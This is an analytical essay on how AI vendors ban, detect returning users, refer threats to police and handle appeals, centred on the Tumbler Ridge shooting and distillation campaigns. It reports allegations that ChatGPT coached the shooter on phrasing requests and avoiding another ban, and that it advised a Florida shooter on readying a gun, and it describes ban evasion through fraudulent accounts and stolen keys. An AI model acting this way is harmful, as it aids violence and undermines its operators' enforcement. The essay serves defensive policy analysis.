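On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

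OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral. According to Mother Jones, a group of staff had debated telling the police before the company's leaders decided against it.

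The user opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it failed to detect her. The company found the second account only after the police had published her name, and then shared it with the police. The account may have gone unrecognised for most of eight months.

OpenAI has since said in court that its updates in autumn 2025 led ChatGPT to answer her more cautiously. She wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI cited this in defence of its safeguards. But it had closed her first account in June, so it must be describing another account, which it did not know at the time belonged to a banned user.

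O’Leary promised four changes:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its rules for referring users to the police. It had already relaxed them so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the relaxed rules, it would have referred the June 2025 account.
- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct distressed users to help in their own area.
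- OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users, giving priority to the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag violence.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it was "cold comfort" for the families that the new rules would have led to a referral, AP reported. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

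A referral might not have prevented the killings, since the police already knew her. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had at one point removed guns from the house and later returned them, though the authorities said she did not use those guns in the killings. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. But this history is also a good reason to think a referral would have been useful, because the conversations OpenAI had and the history the police had could have looked much more serious together.

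#### Admissions and allegations

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI admits that it banned the first account, decided not to call the police and failed to notice the second account, but it disputes much of the rest.

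| | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| The threat in June 2025 | Safety staff judged it credible and urged a referral, but leaders overruled them | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved, and investigators do not report to him |
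| The second account | There were no safeguards to evade | She got past a system for detecting repeat violators |
| ChatGPT's answers | It helped her plan the attack | It refused her prompts over 1,800 times and recommended professional help over 500 times |
| Legal responsibility | Negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooter | It had no legal duty to warn the police |

The allegations about Lehane come from the September complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who also rejected the claim that public relations played a part. One complaint makes the allegation only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

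The claim that no safeguards existed rests on a customer service message in which, according to Dupré in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, OpenAI told people whose accounts had closed that they could register again immediately with a different email address. The message refers to the "deletion" of an account, so OpenAI may have written it for people who had left voluntarily. Even so, OpenAI's help pages should not contradict its bans. Dupré also infers from OpenAI's February letter that the second account carried the shooter's real name. If so, a very simple check could have detected it, though a name alone is weak evidence when many people share it.

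Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) reports that the chatbot coached the shooter to phrase her requests cleverly, and MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says its tips included how to avoid another ban. If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT undermined the work of OpenAI's own enforcement staff. Refusing to advise users on evading the vendor's bans is an obvious safeguard, and much cheaper than most.

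The public may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep the chat logs entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as guidance on making weapons, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person.

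### When to tell the police

People who plan violence may never type out whom they will attack and when, so OpenAI's old threshold, which required those details, would miss many of them. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also sends the police to many more harmless people. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police have often reacted badly to genuine reports.

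To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a vendor's reviewers confirm that 20,000 accounts a year contain disturbing talk of violence, and 20 of them belong to people who will attack someone. If the vendor refers every account, the police must investigate 999 harmless people for each attacker. If specialists first examine the accounts and refer only 500, including 15 of the 20 attackers, the police investigate about 32 harmless people for each attacker, but five attackers are not referred.

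No threshold avoids both kinds of error. The best available improvement is to gather more information, as threat assessment teams do. These teams combine mental health and police expertise and collect what family, teachers and the authorities know about a person, whereas an AI company usually knows only what the person has typed. This is a strong argument for referring more cases to such teams, where they exist locally, rather than asking company reviewers to predict violence from a transcript.

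OpenAI's August 2025 policy allowed referrals to law enforcement for imminent threats to others but not for self-harm, to respect users' privacy. This protects many people who want to confide in a chatbot. But Mother Jones notes that suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings, so some users reviewers consider a danger only to themselves may also be a danger to others.

Vendors see much less of what happens in business accounts. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under terms that largely keep OpenAI from reading their conversations. One industry source called this "a total blind spot". A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that most of about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence at work. An employer that monitors its accounts may be better placed than the vendor to notice such cases.

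Human review does not guarantee caution either. In a separate lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former partner's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a staff member reversed the decision the next day. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint says the chat logs included the names of people he was targeting. A judge has since ordered that the account stay blocked. A vendor could reduce such errors by requiring a second reviewer to approve restoring any account it closed over a threat to life.

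The company now makes these decisions largely by itself. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. A legal duty to report would make referrals less dependent on one company's judgement. It would also push vendors to report too much, because they would be liable for failing to report but probably not for a false alarm. A law could limit this by defining the threshold narrowly and shielding vendors from liability if they applied it carefully, whether or not they reported.

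#### Telling other vendors

A banned user can go straight to a competitor that has no reason to know about the ban. Sharing the names of banned people would help prevent this, but one company's mistake would then exclude someone from the whole market. There is a stronger case for sharing technical details of organised fraud, such as the payment cards and network addresses behind a group of fake accounts, because mistakes are easier to reverse and the details reveal less about anybody's private life. If an individual seems likely to hurt someone, it is better to tell the police than a rival company, because only the police can do more than close another account.

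### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Organised groups plan for bans from the start. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

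The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce in a month, so an account like that doesn't stand out by itself. The vendor can detect the campaign only by noticing what the accounts have in common, and banning one account removes only about 0.004% of the operation.

Later accusations were larger. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that nearly 25,000 fake accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary on the news aggregator ClawBeat. OpenAI similarly told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found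 ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in these accusations as well as a security one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and standard industry practice begins. But using fraudulent accounts is a clearer violation than the distillation, because the accused companies could not have opened accounts honestly from regions that Anthropic does not serve.

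The September account also describes methods that banning the misuser's own accounts cannot stop. Some operations used stolen API keys, so their requests arrived under honest customers' names. Others bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from resellers. To stop these methods, the vendor has to help customers secure their keys or act against the resellers.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce how much useful data distillers get from each account. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A campaign that would previously have collected 16 million useful exchanges would now get 1.6 million with a 90% cut and 160,000 with a 99% cut. Even a 90% cut limits distillation more than closing thousands of accounts that the operator can replace.

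### When returning stops paying

Misusers who want money will stay away if returning is unprofitable, so a vendor rarely has to make it impossible. Suppose a new account costs a misuser $25, earns $10 a day and lasts ten days before the vendor detects it. Each account brings in $100 and leaves a profit of $75, so the misuser will keep coming back.

A banned user profits from returning as long as the daily value of access, multiplied by the number of days before detection, exceeds the cost of a new account. With these numbers, the break-even point is a detection time of two and a half days or an account cost of $100.

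| Vendor's change | Cost of account | Days before detection | Value per day | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | 10 | $10 | $75 |
| Faster detection | $25 | 2 | $10 | −$5 |
| Costlier accounts | $110 | 10 | $10 | −$10 |
| Some of both | $60 | 5 | $10 | −$10 |
| Tight limits on new accounts | $25 | 10 | $2 | −$5 |

The fourth row is often the most practical, because two moderate changes can achieve what would otherwise need one drastic change. The approach in the last row is to give new accounts low usage limits for their first weeks. A misuser who keeps losing accounts never gets past these limits, while an honest customer faces them only once.

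Raising the price of an account works similarly. A misuser who loses an account every ten days pays about 36 times a year, while an honest customer pays once. But $110 is still far too much for a student who wants help with an essay. The vendor could instead take a deposit and return it after a few months of normal use. This would cost most honest customers little, but anyone the vendor banned by mistake would lose money as well as access.

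A vendor can also judge its checks by the market price of ready-made accounts. If verified accounts for its service sell for $5, the checks add at most about $5 to a banned user's cost of returning, however thorough they seem. A rise in that price would be better evidence of progress than more bans.

Higher account prices are less likely to deter campaigns with rich sponsors. At $25 each, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $600,000, or just under 4 cents per exchange. At $110 each, the cost would be about 17 cents per exchange, which a company training a frontier model might be willing to pay. Making 99% of the exchanges useless would raise the cost of each useful one to $3.75, even if accounts still cost $25.

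Some misuse also takes very little time. If a person wants one dangerous answer, detection after two days is too late, and only safeguards on the answer itself will help. The calculation also doesn't describe someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who was not trying to make a profit. A free account takes a few minutes to open, and a person fixated on violence may value it at far more than any vendor could charge.

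### Choosing the barriers

Vendors can make it harder for banned users to return by adding checks at sign-up or by looking for links between new accounts and banned ones, but every option burdens honest people in some way.

| Barrier | Difficulty for the evader | Privacy cost | Honest users it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Low for anyone with stolen cards, higher for others | Reveals a billing identity | People without a card |
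| Phone number | Low, since extra numbers are cheap | Ties the account to a number used elsewhere | People who share a phone or have none |
| Identity document | High for one person, lower for groups that can recruit or buy identities | Severe if the records leak | People without papers, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Device matching | Moderate, often the price of another device | Tracks a device across accounts | Families, library users and second-hand buyers |
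| Behaviour matching | High for campaigns that must repeat the same work | Requires analysis of what people write | People whose legitimate work resembles the misuse |

Payment checks are the easiest to justify because paying customers have to provide a card anyway. They stop casual evaders who have only one card, but they do little to hinder organised groups, as the stolen cards in Anthropic's September report show. They work on a free service only if the vendor requires a card from everyone, which would exclude many of its poorest users.

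Requiring identity documents works best against a lone individual, who has only one legal identity, but a large organisation can find other people willing to verify accounts for it. Document checks are also too intrusive for most uses. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, and collecting all their passports to keep out a small number of misusers would create an attractive target for thieves. It makes more sense to ask for documents only before granting the most dangerous capabilities, as trusted access programmes do, or when an account strongly resembles one that the vendor closed for a serious offence.

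A device ban costs more to evade when the device is the product. Someone whose console Nintendo has banned must buy another, whereas someone banned from a chatbot can borrow a phone or use a library computer. Banning that computer would mainly affect the library's other users.

Behaviour matching is the most promising defence against large networks, because a group that wants millions of answers on particular skills has to keep asking for them, whatever names and cards it uses. It is much less reliable against individuals, who write fewer messages and may change the subject. It is also the most intrusive method, because the vendor must examine innocent users' conversations to rule them out.

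Even a matching system that wrongly linked only 0.01% of 800 million users to banned accounts would lock out 80,000 innocent people. Vendors should therefore usually review a match before banning the user. This is practical if they search first for the people they most need to keep out. A list of users banned for apparent plans to kill would be short compared with a list of all banned users, so reviewers could check each likely match by hand. OpenAI's promise to prioritise the highest-risk offenders is sensible for this reason.

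### Losing sight of a dangerous user

Some threat assessment specialists worry that a ban merely sends a dangerous person elsewhere. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that closing the Tumbler Ridge account looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by choosing to "cut ties" and let the person use another chatbot. Another specialist had often seen people get around a ban and carry on. While an account stays open, the vendor can see whether the person's plans are becoming more definite.

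A vendor that leaves an account open to watch it is also still supplying the tool. Chat logs obtained by a Florida television station indicate that, less than three minutes before a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, ChatGPT told a man how to make his gun ready to fire. To leave an account open, the vendor must be confident that the model will refuse every harmful request, including those that look innocent. If the model fails to refuse one, the vendor will have helped someone it already believed to be dangerous.

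Continued access can also do some good. A chatbot can recommend professional help, and a person who trusts it may listen. But OpenAI's figure of more than 500 such recommendations to one user is discouraging. She also responded to the more cautious answers by saying she would use a different model. A vendor cannot count on careful answers to keep a determined user where it can monitor them.

Leaving an account open to watch the user is useful only if somebody will act on what they see, so a company that has decided not to contact the police gains very little from it. If the company does contact them, the police may want the account to stay open for a few days while they find the person. The police should make that decision, and the account should stay open only for a short period, with staff reading the conversations as they happen. Otherwise the company should close the account, keep the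 evidence and actively search for a second account belonging to the same person.

A vendor has more reason to wait when it finds organised fraud. Leaving a few fake accounts open for a week can reveal hundreds of others. The operators copy some of the model's answers in the meantime, but the delay puts nobody's life at risk. The vendor can then close the whole network at once, before the operators work out which accounts it has found.

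## Mistaken penalties, notice and appeal

Even an accurate detector flags many innocent people when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 (0.1%) are misusers, and its detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the vendor banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban 90,000 misusers and 99,900 innocent users.

The detector wrongly flags only one innocent user in 1,000, but the service has 999 innocent users for every misuser. If 1% of users were misusers, the same detector would flag 900,000 misusers and 99,000 innocent users, and only about 10% of its flags would be wrong. A vendor needs to know roughly how common the misuse is to decide what action a flag justifies. A detector accurate enough for spam may be far too inaccurate for rarer misuse, such as planning an attack.

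A second check before the penalty can help a lot, as these invented figures show.

| Check before the penalty | Misusers penalised | Innocent users penalised | Innocent share of those penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 99,900 | 53% |
| Human review | 85,500 | 9,990 | 10% |
| Independent second signal | 72,000 | 999 | 1% |
| Second signal that shares the detector's mistakes | 72,000 | 49,950 | 41% |

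The human reviewers in the second row confirm 95% of the flagged misusers and clear 90% of the innocent users. At five minutes a case, they need about 15,800 hours, or roughly ten people working full time for a year. A service with 100 million users should be able to afford that.

Two detectors are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. The independent signal might be a payment card that also appears on accounts the vendor has already banned. It confirms 80% of the flagged misusers but only 1% of the flagged innocent users. In the last row, the second signal is another classifier that reads the same text, and it also flags half of the innocent users the first one flagged.

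Each check also lets some misusers escape. If waiting could be dangerous, the vendor can pause the account first and have somebody review it within hours. For most other misuse, the vendor can wait for the review or use a mild measure in the meantime, such as a fallback model.

### What appeal figures can and cannot show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of its bans, the appeals against them and the appeals that succeed.

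| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The grounds for a ban have also changed. For late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but from the next report onwards it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

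The last column does not show Anthropic's error rate, because users did not appeal 96.5% of the bans in early 2026. Many of them presumably knew they had broken the rules, and fraudsters with thousands of accounts had little reason to appeal the loss of one. But some innocent users also don't appeal, especially if the account was free. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate may fall outside this range, because reviewers can uphold a mistaken ban or give a guilty user a second chance.

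A vendor could measure its error rate much better by having experienced staff review 1,000 randomly chosen bans, most of which nobody had appealed. The reviewers would not know how any appeal had ended. If they found that 3% of the bans were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. This is very little work for a company that already handles hundreds of thousands of appeals.

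Comparable figures from other AI companies are hard to find. OpenAI reports on complaints in the European Union under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. But according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company reports warnings under the heading for suspensions, so its suspension count includes people who never lost access.

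Social networks and online marketplaces publish much more. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with YouTube at 10% and the fashion retailer SHEIN at 94%. These decisions include removals of single posts and products, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI company bans the wrong person. The gap between YouTube and SHEIN is also far too wide to be explained by differences in accuracy alone.

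Few people take a dispute further. Maynard counts 7,770 cases that independent dispute bodies decided in that half-year, and the platforms lost 85% of them. Much of that loss rate may be because people with strong cases are the most likely to persist, but companies may also be too lenient when they review their own decisions.

### The wrongful suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused it to suspend some users incorrectly. The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to the outage-tracking site Pulsetic (*Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026). OpenAI restored the accounts first and then had to repair the users' subscriptions and credits.

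In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained of being left out when OpenAI restored accounts. Madbaron said that people who waited got their accounts back, but those who had appealed early and lost did not. An OpenAI employee replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually. The dates fit this reply, because Madbaron remembered the bans as "probably on Thursday" and the mass suspension was on Friday 5 June. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the ban was justified.

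The employee also confirmed that support staff could not start a second review once OpenAI had issued a final decision. That rule is reasonable when a user repeats the same argument, but it should not apply when the vendor discovers that its detector was faulty. The vendor should then reopen every decision that relied on the detector, including those upheld on appeal, without waiting for users to ask.

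Users reported another wave of bans around 25 June, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, at least two people said that OpenAI had closed their accounts despite having approved them for cybersecurity work. One participant quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. Another said their appeal failed within ten minutes. OpenAI staff said they were investigating the bans but had not found the cause. If the quoted email is genuine, at least one ban was a mistake, but the other cases are supported only by the users' own statements.

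Participants in *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans* (2026) suspected a billing fault. Some had recently changed plans, and OpenAI confirmed a billing problem that day in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). The timing suggests a link, but the confirmed problem was wrongly cancelled subscriptions, and one user reported being banned for "Cyber Abuse".

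*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, into 47 types of harm. Complaints like these were common enough to have their own types, wrongful account bans and the absence of human recourse. The study covers AI of every kind, so some of the posts may concern social networks that use AI to moderate their users. Nobody checked whether the bans were mistaken. The researchers also told the model to leave out generic complaints about account access, so the number of posts about wrongful bans would be a poor measure of how common such bans are.

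### A fair procedure

A fair procedure must let an innocent person find out what happened, respond to it and recover what they lost. It should include at least the following.

| Element | What the user should get |
|---|---|
| Stated rule | A published list of violations and the usual penalty for each |
| Notice | A message as soon as the penalty begins, by email and at login |
| Reasons | The rule, the date and the conduct in question |
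| Human reviewer | Somebody who did not make the first decision and has the power to reverse it |
| Deadline | A date by which the vendor will answer |
| Data export | A copy of their work, even while the appeal is pending |
| Refund | Money back for time they paid for and could not use |
| End date | The day the penalty ends, or the day they may apply to return |

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. All six allowed both suspension and termination, but none explained which violations led to which. Claude's terms also mentioned degrading the service, without saying what that meant. All six held users responsible for the model's answers as well as their own requests, although users can't see or change how the model produces an answer. Before penalising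 someone for an answer, a vendor should at least check that the person was trying to get it.

Only four of the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offered any human involvement in decisions about suspension or termination. OpenAI wrote in its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 that an automated system tracks violations and sends warnings, that people usually review violations that could end an account, and that a "human agent" reviews appeals. The users who complained in June 2026 doubted this. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl described receiving only automated replies after more than three years as a paying customer. A form letter does not prove that nobody read the appeal, and a person in a hurry could reject one within ten minutes. OpenAI could resolve this by stating in each decision whether a human made it.

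Appeal deadlines matter most for short penalties. If a vendor suspends an innocent user for seven days and takes ten to answer the appeal, the user serves the whole suspension. Anthropic warns banned users that replies are taking longer than normal, but gives no date. Its appeal form also requires users to log in, which presumably excludes anyone whose password a thief has changed. If a vendor misses its own deadline, it could restore the account with low usage limits until someone decides the appeal, except where wrongly restoring access could endanger lives.

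An end date makes a penalty easier to accept and lifts some mistaken penalties that appeals missed. A vendor can give even a ban an end date by letting people apply to return after a year, unless they were banned for fraud or planned violence.

#### How much to tell an attacker

Vendors have a good reason to keep some of their evidence secret. If a notice explains that the vendor linked two accounts through a shared payment card, the fraudster will use a different card next time. Replies to appeals, like notices of a downgrade, can also help attackers probe the detector. In a criminal case, a detailed notice may alert a suspect before the police are ready.

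A vendor can explain what it believes the user did without revealing how it found out. A guilty user learns nothing new from a notice such as "You asked for working malware on 12 May", but an innocent user can learn from it that somebody else may have used the account, or that the vendor misread a classroom exercise. A vague notice such as "You violated our policies" doesn't give either user a specific accusation to answer.

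Fraud cases are harder because the accusation often rests entirely on a link between accounts. An innocent person who shares a card or a computer with a fraudster can't contest a link that the vendor refuses to name. The vendor could state the type of link, such as a shared payment method, and let a reviewer who can see all the evidence weigh the user's explanation. This gives fraudsters a small hint, but many already assume vendors compare cards and devices. If the police ask for silence, the vendor can delay sending its reasons until a set date.

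### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA makes several of these elements compulsory, but which ones apply depends on the type of service.

| Duty | Services covered | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services, including search engines | Explain its restrictions and apply them proportionately |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | State the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to object |
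| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone |
| Outside review (Article 21) | Online platforms | Engage with a certified dispute body, whose decision is not binding |
| Suspension for misuse (Article 23) | Online platforms | Warn first, then suspend for a reasonable period |

A hosting service stores information for its users, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. The platform duties do not apply to most small companies. Articles 17 and 20 cover penalties for illegal content and for content that breaks the company's terms, so they may not cover a ban based on the user's country of residence. Under Article 17, companies also don't have to give reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, which is a narrow application of the argument for secrecy.

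Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A platform must consider how serious the violations are, what the user seems to have intended, and what share of the user's posts are violations. The last factor protects heavy users, who collect more violations than others because they post more. Accounting for that share would be a sensible addition to many strike schemes.

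The same article lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard finds that the largest platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, including 1.52 million times by YouTube. This is twice the number of suspensions for illegal content. A vendor overwhelmed by appeals from fraudsters may need such a power, but the power could easily block an innocent person who keeps appealing because nobody has read the appeal.

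#### Whether the Act covers chatbots

AI chatbots do not fit these types well. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions as well as searching the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing its service's risks to fundamental rights.

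The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act may change little for a banned user, because the duties to handle complaints and accept outside review apply to online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though they think OpenAI may have to include it in its risk assessment. That assessment could cover wrongful bans, but it would not give banned users a right to appeal.

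Part of an AI service, such as a public catalogue of user-built chatbots, can still count as a platform. In its 2025 report, which covers its catalogue, its developer forum and ChatGPT itself, OpenAI tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA.

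Outside review is not yet a realistic option for most chatbot users. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a certified dispute body that hears cases about suspended accounts, but the body covers only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

EU data protection law may help where the DSA does not. It generally entitles people to human intervention when a company's fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Pandit and colleagues argue that suspending or terminating an AI account has legal effects because it changes a binding contract. A court might disagree about a free account used for recipes, but a programmer who loses the tool they work with has a strong case.

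### Features and subscriptions already paid for

A user who has paid in advance can lose money as well as access. The forum participant who received the apology email had paid on 7 June and lost the account on 25 June, and said OpenAI restored it on the free plan. Another user gave the price of ChatGPT Pro as $200 a month, and at that rate the 12 unused days were worth $80. When the vendor is at fault, it should refund this money or extend the subscription without waiting for a request.

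Vendors should usually refund the unused time of guilty users as well. Suppose a vendor charges $1,200 a year and keeps the fee when it bans someone. A person banned after one month loses $1,100, while someone banned for the same offence after eleven months loses $100. The vendor also profits from banning people early, which is a bad incentive for a company that judges its own cases. The vendor could fairly deduct from the refund the cost of any damage it can prove.

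Features of a product that somebody owns are harder to value. In *Tesla Took What I Paid For*, Hernas gives an owner's account of losing features that Tesla disabled remotely in April 2026, including a driving package that cost €6,200 plus tax. Hernas admits to using a device that switched on Full Self-Driving where Tesla had not enabled it, but says that Tesla also removed the car's ability to stop at traffic lights and stop signs, and that two service centres refused to restore it under warranty. Hernas adds that Full Self-Driving has since become legal where the car is registered.

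EU law limits the contract terms a company can rely on when it disables a paid feature, but does not forbid disabling one. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a company end the contract and keep money paid for services it has not yet supplied. EU sales law also covers a product's built-in software for at least two years after delivery, although Tesla could reply that the owner's device caused the loss.

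A court would probably look at each function separately. Tesla had a good reason to switch off Full Self-Driving in a country that had not approved it, but little reason to disable traffic-light recognition if that was lawful and the owner had paid for it. It also matters whether the loss is permanent. Once the device is gone and the feature is legal, a continuing ban no longer prevents any misuse, so the company has to defend it only as punishment. The safest course for a vendor is to disable only the function the customer misused, explain how to get it back, and refund its remaining value if it will never be restored.

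### Penalties that fall on other people

Many penalties also affect people who broke no rule, most often because they share an account with someone who did. When Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, its members lose access even if their own accounts are in good standing. Each member can request a review, which is better than relying on an administrator who may be responsible for the activity.

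Shared penalties also multiply the effect of the detector's mistakes. Suppose a company has 500 employees, all innocent, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of people a year. The chance that it flags at least one of them in a given year is about 39%. If one flag pauses the whole organisation, the company should expect to wrongly lose its AI tools roughly every two or three years. The risk is higher for larger customers, so a vendor should require much stronger evidence before it acts against an organisation than against a single user.

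The customers of an app built on somebody else's model are in a weaker position than employees. They have no contract with the model's vendor and usually no way to appeal if it cuts off the app. The app's developer should be able to appeal on their behalf, and could reduce the risk by arranging a second supplier in advance.

A ban on a device can also pass to its next owner. Someone who buys a used Tesla or console may discover only afterwards that the manufacturer has permanently disabled part of it. If every ban ended on sale, an offender could escape it by pretending to sell the car to a relative. The manufacturer could instead let buyers check a device's status before they pay, and lift the ban once a new owner has proved the purchase and a technician has confirmed that no forbidden equipment remains. Status checks would also make the original penalty fairer, because the offender would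 bear the cost through a lower resale price.

People in excluded regions can lose their accounts however well they behave. Someone who signs up for Claude from an unsupported country breaks Anthropic's rules even if they only want help with homework. Because the offence is their location, good conduct cannot end the penalty, and an appeal can only correct a mistake about where they were, such as one caused by a network that routes traffic through another country. Blocking such people at sign-up would be kinder than banning them later, when they have already paid and stored their work.

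### A safe harbour for researchers

To test whether a model will help with a crime, safety researchers have to ask it to, which is the behavior misuse detectors look for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers who were working in good faith, without warning, reasons or a chance to appeal. They cited an article that Southen, one of their co-authors, wrote with Marcus, so this evidence is not fully independent.

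The threat of suspension affects more research than suspensions themselves do. Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions among themselves and with their peers, that some researchers choose less sensitive topics, delay publication or share findings only with friends. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that use the same model. The company then learns less about its product's faults, while criminals, who don't publish what they find, keep looking for them.

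The proposal has two parts. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Because any misuser can claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofit groups decide who gets a protected account. Alternatively, companies could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

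Approving researchers in advance keeps out most impostors, but it favours people with connections, which Longpre and colleagues already criticise in the companies' own access programmes. Anyone can appeal, but researchers lose access until the appeal is decided. The two would work better together, with protected accounts for people who plan their tests and a fast appeal for those who find a fault by chance.

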